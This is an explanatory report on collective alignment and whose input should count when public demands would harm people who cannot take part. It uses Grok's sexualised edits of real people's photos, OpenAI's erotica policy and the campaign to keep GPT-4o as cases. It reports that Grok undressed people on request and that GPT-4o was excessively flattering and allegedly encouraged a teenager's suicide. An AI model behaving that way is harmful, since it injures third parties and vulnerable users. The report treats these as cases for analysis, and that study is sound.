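# Whose Input Should Count When Public Input on AI Behaviour Would Harm People Who Cannot Take Part

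## What is collective alignment, and how do harmful demands enter it?

Collective alignment is any process that uses input from many people to decide how an AI model should behave. The models are mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and tools that generate or edit images. Developers have to decide how a model answers questions about abortion, whether it writes erotica, and what it does when a user wants help with something that would hurt someone else.

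Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Someone must choose whose values those will be, which is not an engineering problem, so *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that alignment should proceed democratically. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that developers cannot settle the choice using data about what people already do or believe, since people can be mistaken about what they ought to do. He also warns that an AI that follows human wishes may need limits on its ability to do so, because some people will wish to harm others.

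### How human input reaches a model

The most widely used route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe in three steps in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. First, human raters see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the one they prefer. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to give answers numerical scores that predict the raters' choices as well as possible. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is $e^{r(A)}/(e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)})$, where $r$ is the score. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred; if one answer leads by one point, its chance is about 73%. Finally, the developer trains the original model by trial and error to produce answers that score highly.

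The method assumes that everyone's choices reflect one true scoring function, plus noise. It therefore combines the ratings of people who disagree into a single score, though nobody has openly chosen how to weigh their views. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of a large collection of people's stated preferences about chatbots, warns that this can erase minority views. Raters in a minority still have some effect on the score, but people who rated nothing affect it only if a rater happened to have them in mind.

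Input can also arrive through a constitution or model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave and is used in training or judging it. In constitutional AI, a technique Anthropic introduced, developers write principles, and a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using them. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace human ratings. This shifts influence from the raters to whoever words the document. Anthropic's first constitution was a short list. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, describes the January 2026 version as an extended explanation of why the model should behave in certain ways. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that its content directly shapes the model's behaviour.

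OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which hold until someone asks for something different. The public might still get a hard rule changed through a consultation. A *fixed limit* is a rule that participants' input cannot override within the consultation. OpenAI has announced a policy weaker than a fixed limit, under which the higher a rule stands in the Spec's hierarchy, the less likely the company is to change it in response to public input.

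Surveys and online deliberation inform these documents. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had about a thousand Americans propose and vote on principles, and trained a model on the result. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about a thousand people in 19 countries ranked model answers. The company then compared the rankings with its Spec. The newest variant, tested by Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, uses AI agents that interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf with other agents. The 746 people who tried the system liked it better than giving their views to a single AI model, though most would rather have spoken for themselves.

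### Where someone decides whose input counts

Baum (2020) examines proposals to have AI follow the aggregate views of society and points out that society has no single aggregate view. Designers have to decide whose views to include, how to identify them and how to combine them. He calls the first of these decisions *standing*. This report uses the word slightly more broadly, to mean a claim to be counted, either by having a say or by having one's interests weighed. A newborn, for example, can have its interests weighed without having a say.

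A working process requires many decisions, starting with whom to recruit. "The public" might mean a product's users, people who answer paid surveys, or anyone who submits a complaint. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) shows that these groups differ in who joins them and in what researchers can learn from their answers. Academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and nobody quite knows how that affects the sample. Huang and colleagues matched their participants to the adult population of the United States by age, gender, income and region, but first screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The filter was reasonable, since pilots without it produced poor data, but it also removed people whom the model might affect. OpenAI also limited participation to people who could read English.

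Then someone writes the questions. OpenAI chose the prompts in advance and showed participants four answers to each. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings and could add their own criteria. OpenAI acknowledges as a limitation that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, for example erotica without considering children's safety. A respondent who ranked an explicit answer first had therefore told OpenAI what she preferred to read, but not what risk to a child she would accept in exchange.

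Moderators decide which contributions other participants see. In the process that Huang and colleagues ran, participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything off topic. The researchers also removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, correctly reasoning that a constitution cannot give a model the means to report anything. But that demand might have protected third parties, so moderation can filter out protective demands as well as harmful ones.

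Next comes the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many votes, rankings or statements into one decision. The choice of rule can settle the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which three respectable rules pick three different winners from the same ballots:

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Awards points for each place in a voter's ranking | C |
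| Instant runoff | Removes the option with the fewest first places, then recounts | A |
| Ranked pairs | Compares options two at a time and drops the narrowest majority if the results run in a circle | B |

Huang and colleagues used a rule meant to protect minorities. They sorted voters into two opinion groups and multiplied the groups' rates of agreement with each statement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 30% in the other scored 0.27, below the cut-off of about 0.72 for entering the constitution. However, the rule protects only groups that vote, which excludes toddlers.

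When AI agents combine people's input, the instructions people give the agents can also influence the result. In 5,947 simulated discussions about dividing a budget, Anthis and colleagues found that the result moved towards a person's wishes when that person told their agent to write more or cooperate less.

Finally, someone reviews the results. OpenAI's staff adopted some of the changes its survey suggested, deferred some, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. They considered dangers that the rankings could not show, such as mass manipulation, and did not ask participants to confirm the final proposals. At this stage a company can protect people the survey left out, but it can also overrule the public for its own convenience, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which it has done.

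### Absent parties and harmful demands

An *absent party* is someone affected by a model's behaviour who cannot take part in the process that shapes it. Young children, future generations and animals are the clearest cases. Conitzer and colleagues suggest in a footnote that small children and animals, whose preferences are hard to elicit, might need "dedicated others" to represent them. A *stand-in* represents an absent party in this way, and may be a person, an office or an AI system.

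Many other people are missing from these processes but are not absent in this sense. Designers use the term *indirect stakeholders* for everyone a system can affect without their ever interacting with it, and *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) traces the term to the value-sensitive design school. Many of these people could speak for themselves if asked. *Which Humans?* (2025) discusses algorithms that help child welfare agencies decide where to place a child, and warns of the damage when designers fail to consult foster youth, foster families and caseworkers. A sixteen-year-old in foster care can answer questions about her own life, so if she is missing, the problem is recruitment, and inviting her will fix it.

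A six-month-old cannot give an opinion, and neither can someone who will be born in 2150. Somebody else has to judge what is good for them, and may judge badly or serve other ends. Designers can do harm by confusing these people with the teenager, who could be asked. If they treat her as unable to take part, they have an excuse to speak for her. If they treat the infant as a gap in the sample, they will look for a larger sample, which still won't include the infant's opinion.

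A *harmful demand* is a request made in such a process that, if granted, would set back important interests of an absent party. The definition depends on the request's effects, so the person making it need not intend harm. Someone who wants a chatbot to write erotica without checking ages, for example, may be thinking only of her own privacy. A participant in an online deliberation may write the demand out, while a rater may make the same demand implicitly, perhaps without noticing, by repeatedly preferring answers that comply over answers that refuse. Sometimes the company introduces the demand itself by asking about it in a survey.

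One old proposal would avoid taking such demands at face value. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that a very advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were closer to the people they wish to be, as far as their wishes would then agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, specifies that these people are all living humans, including young children. In Yudkowsky's illustration, Fred decides to murder Steve out of a hatred that Fred would disown on reflection, so Fred's extrapolated wishes do not include the murder. The processes described above instead record what people want now, given the information they have.

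### The photo example

Suppose a company asks users of its image tool whether the tool may turn photos of real adults into sexual images. Most say yes, but the company has not asked the people in the photos. The example leaves out children because hardly anyone thinks a vote could settle whether to allow such images of children. It is less obvious how much the vote should count when the people in the photos are adults.

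Real users have made this demand in large numbers. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in The New York Times that users of the social network X had found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photos on request. Grok then posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. The reporters conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images, including those of men and children.

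These are counts of images, so they don't show how many users took part or how those users would have voted after some thought. They do suggest that a company relying on its usage records to learn what "the public" wants would have found strong support for the feature.

The women in the pictures could object only once the pictures existed. "I didn't give you my permission," one of them wrote. Under pressure from victims and regulators, X announced in January 2026 that it had blocked the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, the broadcaster DW reported. Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual images privately in Grok's own app and on its website.

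These women are absent parties, even though any adult can fill in a survey, because nobody knows whose photo a user will upload next year and the company therefore cannot invite the people concerned. If one of them happens to be in the sample, she answers a question about photos in general, and her "no" counts for as much as the "yes" of a man who means to use the tool on her. Permission to use her own picture is hers to give or withhold, and no survey of other people can supply it.

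If the company sets the survey result aside, the participants may fairly wonder why it asked. The survey was meant to stop the company from deciding alone how the model behaves, and the company is still deciding alone if it follows only the answers it already agrees with. If it does as the participants say, they get the feature they wanted, and it harms women who had no voice in the decision. A larger or more representative survey of users would make the company surer of what the majority wants, but it would not better protect the women in the photos.

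## How have AI companies handled public demands that could hurt others?

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the American public-input process described earlier, in which 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues, who called the method Collective Constitutional AI, believe it produced the first language model trained on principles the public had chosen together.

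### What a thousand Americans asked for

The researchers wrote their moderation rules before voting began, borrowing from guidelines for Polis, the online platform that collected the votes. Moderation cut the 1,127 submissions to 275, but Huang and colleagues do not report how many were removed for each reason, so readers can't tell how many, if any, were hateful.

Where they could, the moderators reworded statements instead of deleting them. They changed one participant's "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." This made the statement a full sentence but also narrowed the rule, so that it no longer covered a woman who had never used the chatbot but whose photo someone else had uploaded. Under the finished constitution, the model is to choose the answer that users are least likely to view as sexual harassment. Probably nobody meant to leave her out, as the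 researchers were thinking about conversations between a chatbot and its user, where the user is the obvious person to protect.

To show participants what a usable statement looked like, the researchers supplied 21 of their own. One was that the AI should "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". It does not appear among the 75 principles of the finished constitution. Huang and colleagues do not print its vote count, but their list of merged duplicates doesn't include it either, so it most likely missed the cut-off for agreement across the two opinion groups. That cut-off was somewhat arbitrary. The researchers chose it so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. Several other rules about how to treat people outside the conversation also changed or disappeared along the way:

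| Rule | Who proposed it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not harm the user or anyone else | The researchers | Entered the constitution |
| Never sexually harass | A participant | Entered, reworded to cover users |
| Prioritise the needs of marginalised communities | The researchers | Does not appear |
| Respect non-Western perspectives | The researchers, drawing on Anthropic's constitution | Does not appear |
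| Put the common good above individual preferences | The researchers | Failed because the opinion groups disagreed |
| Prefer answers that would be unobjectionable if shared with children | Anthropic's constitution | Has no close match |

The sample included only adults living in the United States, so neither children nor people in non-Western countries could vote on the rules that concerned them. The result is not evidence of hostility, because the researchers did not include the rule about children in their 21 statements and participants may never have had the chance to vote on it. Participants may also not have thought of children while imagining their own conversations with a chatbot.

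Participants endorsed many general protections. Their constitution favours answers that invade privacy least, are least useful for scams and do not help with unlawful acts. Neither the public's constitution nor Anthropic's mentions animals, but when the researchers asked whether dogfights to the death should be banned, the model trained on the public's principles answered that they should be, because they cause "immense suffering". The model trained on Anthropic's principles declined to discuss it. This is only one exchange, but it hints that a model can give a protective answer that nobody wrote into its principles.

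Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the public's principles by training two models that differed only in their constitutions. They measured social bias with a standard test that gives a model too little information to answer a question and checks whether it falls back on a stereotype. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that consulting the public means importing its prejudices, although the researchers had removed hateful statements before anyone could vote for them.

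The harmlessness result is harder to interpret. Human raters talked to two models at once and picked the better response, and the researchers converted 500 comparisons per pair of models into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Anthropic's version scored 22 and the public's version 0, give or take about 9 points each. A 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The researchers call the difference only just significant, and its direction is unclear because their text treats the score as harmlessness while their table labels it harmfulness. They conclude that people would notice little difference between the models. The raters were judging answers given to themselves, and the study did not measure effects on anyone else.

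Huang and colleagues also trained the model on the 75 principles without ranking them. One principle favours the answer that is as helpful to the user as possible, and another the answer that "least invades privacy". These principles conflict when a man wants help writing a post about his ex-wife's medical history, and the participants had not decided which should take priority. The two starting statements that came closest to settling such conflicts, one favouring the common good and the other individual liberty, both failed because the opinion groups disagreed. The researchers left the trade-offs to the model and acknowledge that choosing between principles needs "much more human input and care".

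The exercise had a small direct effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company announced that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### The two requests OpenAI did not grant

In OpenAI's 2025 survey, people ranked ready-made answers without having read the Model Spec for the survey. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers as the Spec would require, then counted how often people agreed with the model, which produced the headline figure of roughly 80% agreement with the Spec. The figure therefore depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, which leaves much open. OpenAI also warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation, which could make agreement look higher than it is.

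Agreement was strongest on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used these disagreements to draft changes to the Spec, sometimes by having a model propose them and sometimes by having a researcher read the responses. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would have wanted the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point that the automated method had missed. Reading responses this way is slow, and OpenAI expects it to become impractical as the number of participants grows.

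One change OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that the revised rule allows political content for a broad audience, about any topic or politician, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. Many participants also wanted the model to write political messages tailored to their readers. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A campaigner could use such a tool to play on a lonely pensioner's fears, and she would have no part in the conversation that produced the message.

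The other request was for erotica for consenting adults, which a "large share" of participants supported. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change because it wanted more research and product work on safeguards first, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports. OpenAI therefore rejected tailored political content as too dangerous but meant to provide erotica once it could do so responsibly, though summaries of the study tend to list the two decisions together.

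The delay was reasonable because participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or, OpenAI adds, the risk of users becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot. A different survey might have asked whether they would accept an age check that let through one teenager in fifty, or one that required every adult to upload a passport. Some of the same people might well have rejected both, which would have given OpenAI useful information.

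### What happened to adult content afterwards

Users had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. In the February 2025 edition, quoted in Kowatek's *ChatGPT can now write erotica as OpenAI eases up on AI paternalism*, the company wrote that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in "age-appropriate contexts". It ruled out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the update as a commitment to intellectual freedom, with guardrails against real harm.

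This was a sensible way to divide the demand. A story about two invented adults has no victim in the way that a fake nude of a classmate does, so OpenAI could consider allowing the story while refusing the picture. The remaining risk was that children might get hold of the erotica. That risk depends more on whether the company knows who is reading than on what the model writes.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 14 October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, noted that the company then faced scrutiny over the chatbot's effects on users' mental health, and that rivals including Elon Musk's xAI already offered more sexually explicit chatbots. Altman defended the decision as a matter of adult freedom, writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and comparing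 the policy to the way society treats R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

The announcement came less than a day after California's governor vetoed a bill requiring safeguards for minors who use companion chatbots. State assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan objected publicly and, in the title of her press release, accused OpenAI of having lobbied against child safety legislation (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025)). She raised the safety of minors, which the survey had left out.

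OpenAI missed its December date and postponed the launch into 2026. Meanwhile, it added rules for younger users to the Spec. The December 2025 edition (copy hosted on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers) refers to Under-18 Principles that the company can switch on for a particular conversation. OpenAI describes them as safeguards on top of its hard rules. They help only if the company can tell that the user is under 18, so the quality of the age check matters at least as much as the wording of the principles.

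### A closer look at what participants valued

Participants in OpenAI's survey ranked answers and also rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). In January 2026, OpenAI published about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 prompts, in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). It also published a shorter version with up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt.

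Several of their examples involve someone outside the conversation. In one prompt, a manager who considers women too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. A criterion that the model should comply as long as its advice was legal received a negative average rating. The popular criteria were that the model should warn the manager of the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, point out the advantages of women in leadership and not encourage advertisements aimed only at men. Another prompt asks for help adopting a child from Guatemala with forged papers and bribes. Participants wanted the model to refuse, explain the risks, including harm to the child, and recommend a lawyer.

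These participants were looking after people who stood to gain nothing from the conversation, so the public does not always ask for permission to hurt others. The criteria also agreed to some extent with OpenAI's own idea of safety. Of the five models that Hitzig and colleagues compared, the lowest-scoring was an internal version of GPT-5 that complies more often with potentially harmful requests.

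But the company wrote the prompts and picked the examples, and the wrongdoing in both examples is obvious. Participants may protect people they have been reminded of and overlook others. The request in the adoption case mentions the child, but a prompt asking for an erotic story does not mention the child who might one day read erotica on a parent's account.

The shorter list also loses some of the disagreement among participants. In the hiring example, they favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone, but neither made the final four. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in their sample, and that criteria from either version may conflict with safety or intellectual freedom. To check whether the criteria captured what people want, they asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new answers to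 140 of the prompts. People preferred the answer that scored better on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the criteria capture some of what people want but not enough for a company to stop asking them.

### Demand without a survey: Grok's image edits

Users can express their preferences without being asked, as they did around the new year of 2026 when they used xAI's chatbot Grok to generate large numbers of sexualised images. The New York Times estimate given earlier is lower than the Center for Countering Digital Hate's partly because it covers nine days rather than eleven. The Center's total included roughly 23,000 images that appeared to show children.

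xAI's initial response was to restrict image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such pictures, but it did nothing for a woman whose harasser had a subscription. X did not announce its block on such edits until the middle of January, by which time governments had begun to act. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one into xAI two days later. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January, after the new restrictions were in place.

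These bodies were asking whether the companies had met their legal duties, including duties to people who had never used the product, so they did not have to work out what Grok's users preferred. No channel inside the company worked quickly enough for the women in the photos, so pressure on their behalf had to come from outside.

OpenAI, by contrast, had a firm written rule against sexual deepfakes almost a year before Grok's users made their demand. When a feature suddenly becomes popular, staff with a written rule have already decided whether popularity is a reason to keep it, though the rule does not guarantee that a model will obey it.

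### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The dispute over GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many users found warm and attentive, is a harder case. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested, some under the hashtag #keep4o, and described losing a friend or a source of support. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT running on GPT-4o had encouraged their son. OpenAI denies responsibility. In October it estimated that about 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that is more than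 a million people.

Altman tried to satisfy both sides. In the October post that announced erotica, he acknowledged that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and he promised a new version whose personality could be more like what people had enjoyed in GPT-4o. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan quoted the remark about restrictions with alarm. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Protests resumed, but this time the company did not reverse its decision.

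The people at risk from GPT-4o were mostly its own users, so the campaign to keep it does not fit the pattern of a majority asking for something at an outsider's expense. The model may have been harming some of the people who most wanted to keep it, while others were probably right that it did them good. A petition cannot distinguish between these groups. Users who have died cannot sign it, and those in the middle of a psychotic episode are unlikely to, so it will tend to overstate how well people got on with the product. Researchers could at least ask adult users how the model affected them in a careful study. A teenager who used the model in secret is closer to an absent party, because consultations of adults exclude him and his parents may not know there is a problem to raise.

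OpenAI's use of the 0.1% figure is also slightly odd. Low usage is a good commercial reason to retire a model, but it is irrelevant to whether the model was dangerous. If usage had been 10%, the case for protecting vulnerable users would have been stronger.

### What the companies' own rules say about third parties

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec lists preventing serious harm to "users or others" among its goals. In its red-line principles, OpenAI (2025) commits never to let its models facilitate severe harms such as terrorism, child abuse or mass surveillance, and not to allow their use for targeted or large-scale manipulation, which is consistent with its refusal of tailored political messages. OpenAI's highest-level hard rules, called *root* rules, mostly prohibit behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the system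 of authority. If two root rules conflict, the model should by default do nothing.

OpenAI sets limits where the harm to others is grave or illegal, but largely stays out of harms that are legal and depend on other people's choices. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI treats it as a violation if the model insists on an ethical justification first. Future smokers are third parties too, but OpenAI reasons that a model which obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society would put the company in the position of judging morality for everyone.

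The photo example does not fit neatly into these categories. A sexualised image of a real woman causes no direct physical harm, and its legality varies by country. The red-line principle on privacy is a commitment to safeguard people's privacy "in their interactions with AI", which most naturally describes the person typing, so the woman in the picture has to rely on the separate line against sexual deepfakes. As with the rewording of "Never sexually harass", a company that pictures its model talking to a user can easily write a rule that covers only the user.

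Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In the January 2026 constitution, Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, including generating sexual material involving children. Otherwise, Claude is supposed to weigh how likely and how severe a harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. It should also consider the safety of vulnerable groups and the interests of non-human beings, which makes this text more explicit about absent parties than the constitution the American public produced in 2023. This approach makes Claude's behaviour harder to predict, because a woman who wants to know whether Claude would edit her photo has to guess how it will weigh the factors.

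Employees wrote both documents. Amanda Askell is the main author of Anthropic's constitution, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it. Anthropic also sought comments from Claude models. At OpenAI, dozens of people have contributed text, any employee can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI credits public feedback with many changes since 2024, but it does not say which of the rules on harm to others came from that feedback.

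More recently, Anthropic has been consulting philosophers, clergy, lawyers, writers, psychologists and civic leaders about the constitution and related questions. Anthropic says these people have done extensive work on what it means to be good, and that it wants to learn from them and their communities. Unlike in the 2023 exercise, the company chooses whom to consult and nobody votes. A child psychologist may well think of children when a thousand adults rating chatbot answers would not. But she would take part only if Anthropic invited her, and the company could ignore her advice.

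## Who is owed a say, and who is owed protection?

Suppose the company with the photo tool decides it should not choose the participants alone, and holds a vote on who may take part. Somebody would first have to decide who may vote on that, and holding another vote would raise the same question again. A group cannot vote on who belongs to it unless someone has already decided who belongs, which political theorists call the *boundary problem*.

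In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely ignored the problem of who should belong to the group that decides. Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory could not solve it, because democracy is a way for a group to make decisions and the group has to exist first. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of Northern Ireland. A Unionist might want a referendum of Northern Ireland alone, or of the whole United Kingdom, while an Irish nationalist would regard both boundaries as a kind of gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats, and counting votes more carefully would not reduce their disagreement.

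An existing electorate is also unlikely to widen itself. In the opening paper of Bowman's collection *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), the political philosopher Robert Goodin recalls the run-up to Britain's Reform Act of 1832. The *Poor Man's Guardian* expected people who gained the vote to help others gain it. Instead, the newly enfranchised middle classes mostly wanted to keep things as they were. Users of an image tool would have a similar reason to refuse a vote to the people in the photos.

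Arrhenius thinks Whelan gave up too early. He separates democracy as an ideal of sharing power fairly from democracy as a practical method, such as a referendum. A referendum cannot justify its own list of voters, but the ideal behind it might. He imagines the United States government asking Americans whether the fallout from a nuclear test should land on Nevada or Mexico, and a large majority picking Mexico. Even if the votes are counted correctly, Mexicans had no part in the decision. A poll of users about other people's photos has much the same fault.

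### Everyone affected, or everyone bound

Arrhenius favours an ideal called the *all-affected principle*, under which the people a decision affects should have influence over it. Conitzer and colleagues take roughly this view of AI. They start from a "stakeholder population" of everyone a system will affect, and treat a sample of participants as an approximation to it. The women in the photos clearly belong in the process under this principle.

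Who does not belong is much less clear. If the company bans the edits, nobody alters any photos, so a test based on actual effects would exclude the women from the vote that protected them. Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle must therefore cover everyone whom any option might affect. But the options depend on who writes the ballot, so it must also cover people whom other possible options might affect. He concluded that, ideally, virtually everyone everywhere would have a vote on virtually everything. Since that is unworkable, he suggested that international law might instead compensate people when decisions made elsewhere damage their interests.

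*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that a principle which includes everybody is useless for drawing boundaries. Whelan and Dahl had the more practical worry that every decision would need its own electorate, because each affects different people. Arrhenius (2004) replies in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that this rules the principle out as an everyday method but not as a standard for judging real procedures. The worry is also smaller for an AI company than for a state, because a company can recruit one sample to discuss image editing and another to discuss erotica for little more than it would cost to ask the same people about both.

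Deciding which effects should count is harder. Arrhenius mentions "nosy preferences". Someone may be miserable about what a neighbour reads, but that should not give him a say in it. A woman whose picture a stranger has sexualised is affected differently from a man who merely dislikes knowing that such pictures exist. Arrhenius says that theorists would need an index of relevant effects, but he does not supply one. Even with an index, giving the woman a vote would not help her much if everyone's vote counted equally, because people with little at stake could easily outnumber her.

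The main rival is the *all-subjected principle*, that everyone who must live under a law should have a say in making it. A country's laws mostly bind the people inside it, which would make this principle narrower, but the political theorist Arash Abizadeh has argued that states also coerce foreigners, for example at their borders. In *On the Demos and Its Kin*, he treats the *demos*, the people entitled to rule themselves, as "in principle unbounded".

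In Bowman's collection, Goodin and Arrhenius show that who should get a vote on a law depends on what it means to be "subject" to it. The American conscription law of 1917 required men aged 21 to 30 to register. If the law subjected only those men to a duty, only they should have voted on it. If it subjected everyone in the world to a conditional duty to register *if* they were men of that age living in America, everyone should have voted. The reading closest to what countries do treats residence as a condition for being subject to the law at all, and age and sex as part of what the law requires. They point out that choosing a reading because it matches current practice assumes what the principle was supposed to justify.

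The photo example shows a different weakness. A rule allowing the edits imposes no duty on the woman in the picture, so nobody could enforce it against her. She might qualify for a say because she could open an account one day, but that would give her only the same standing as the man who wants to edit her photo. A rule forbidding the edits also binds every user, while a rule allowing them binds hardly anyone, so the company could reduce the number of people entitled to a say by allowing more. A defender of the principle could answer that a national law permitting such pictures would subject her to it by taking away her legal protection. This is a fair reply about legislation, but it is less persuasive for a company's model specification, which doesn't change her legal rights.

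### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A stake is the difference the options would make to someone's interests, so feeling strongly about a decision is not enough to give someone a stake. Under this rule, equal votes suit decisions in which people's stakes are roughly equal, such as a general election. A person decides alone when only she has a stake, such as in whether others may beat her.

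Applied to the photo tool with some invented numbers, the proposal has mixed results:

| Who gains and who loses | Equal votes | Votes weighted by stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 users gain 1 unit each; 40 people in photos lose 10 each | 60 to 40 for the edits | 400 to 60 against |
| 1,000 users gain 1 unit each; 20 people in photos lose 48 each | 1,000 to 20 for the edits | 1,000 to 960 for |

Weighting protects the people in the photos in the first case but not in the second. This follows from Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proof that, if everyone votes for their own interests, a weighted majority always chooses the option with the larger total of interests, because each vote is weighted by how much the voter stands to gain or lose. This rules out voting cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also means that enough small gains will outweigh a few very large losses.

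Their theorem allows for extra concern for people who are badly off. Person $i$'s weight in a choice between options $x$ and $y$ is $|f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|$, where $I_i(x)$ measures how well $i$ fares under $x$, and $f$ is a function that rises more slowly the better off someone is. If $f$ is the square root and everyone in the second case starts at 64, a user who rises to 65 gets a weight of about 0.062, and a woman who falls to 16 gets a weight of 4. The thousand users' weights then total about 62 and the women's total 80, so the edits lose. With 1,300 users, the edits win again. A function that favours the badly off more strongly would raise the number of users needed, but some number would still be enough as long as each user's gain has some weight.

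The company could deny that wanting to see a stranger undressed gives anyone a stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view allows this, because they use a theory of justice to measure people's interests. Each woman would then hold the only stake in her own picture and her permission would settle the matter, which seems right. But in that case the theory of justice would have decided the question, and the vote would add nothing. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider the objection that anyone able to measure stakes would not need a vote, and answer that we often know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. That is true of many local planning decisions, but the reply is weaker here, because it is fairly obvious what most of the women would want, and the company could ask permission from any who might agree.

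Two of their more technical points would still help someone designing a consultation. First, a person's stakes depend on which two options are being compared, so designers should measure them for each pair. Suppose the options are to allow all edits, allow them only with the permission of the person shown, or ban them. The person shown has a great deal at stake between the first two options but little between the last two, so one average weight would misrepresent her stakes in both comparisons. Second, voting weight can differ from real influence in a small group. If three panel members have two votes each and a children's advocate has one, any two of the three hold a majority of the seven votes, and the advocate's vote can never change the result.

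Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a variant that weights votes only by how much a decision affects each person, without the adjustment for social justice. They imagine three voters and three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to the one voter who supports it and slightly to the two who oppose it. Equal votes defeat all three proposals and weighted votes pass all three, which gives everyone more control over their own life. They reject a scheme by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca in which everyone receives the same total voting power to divide among decisions. A woman at risk from fake nudes, stalking and scams would have to divide hers among more decisions than someone who faces none of these risks.

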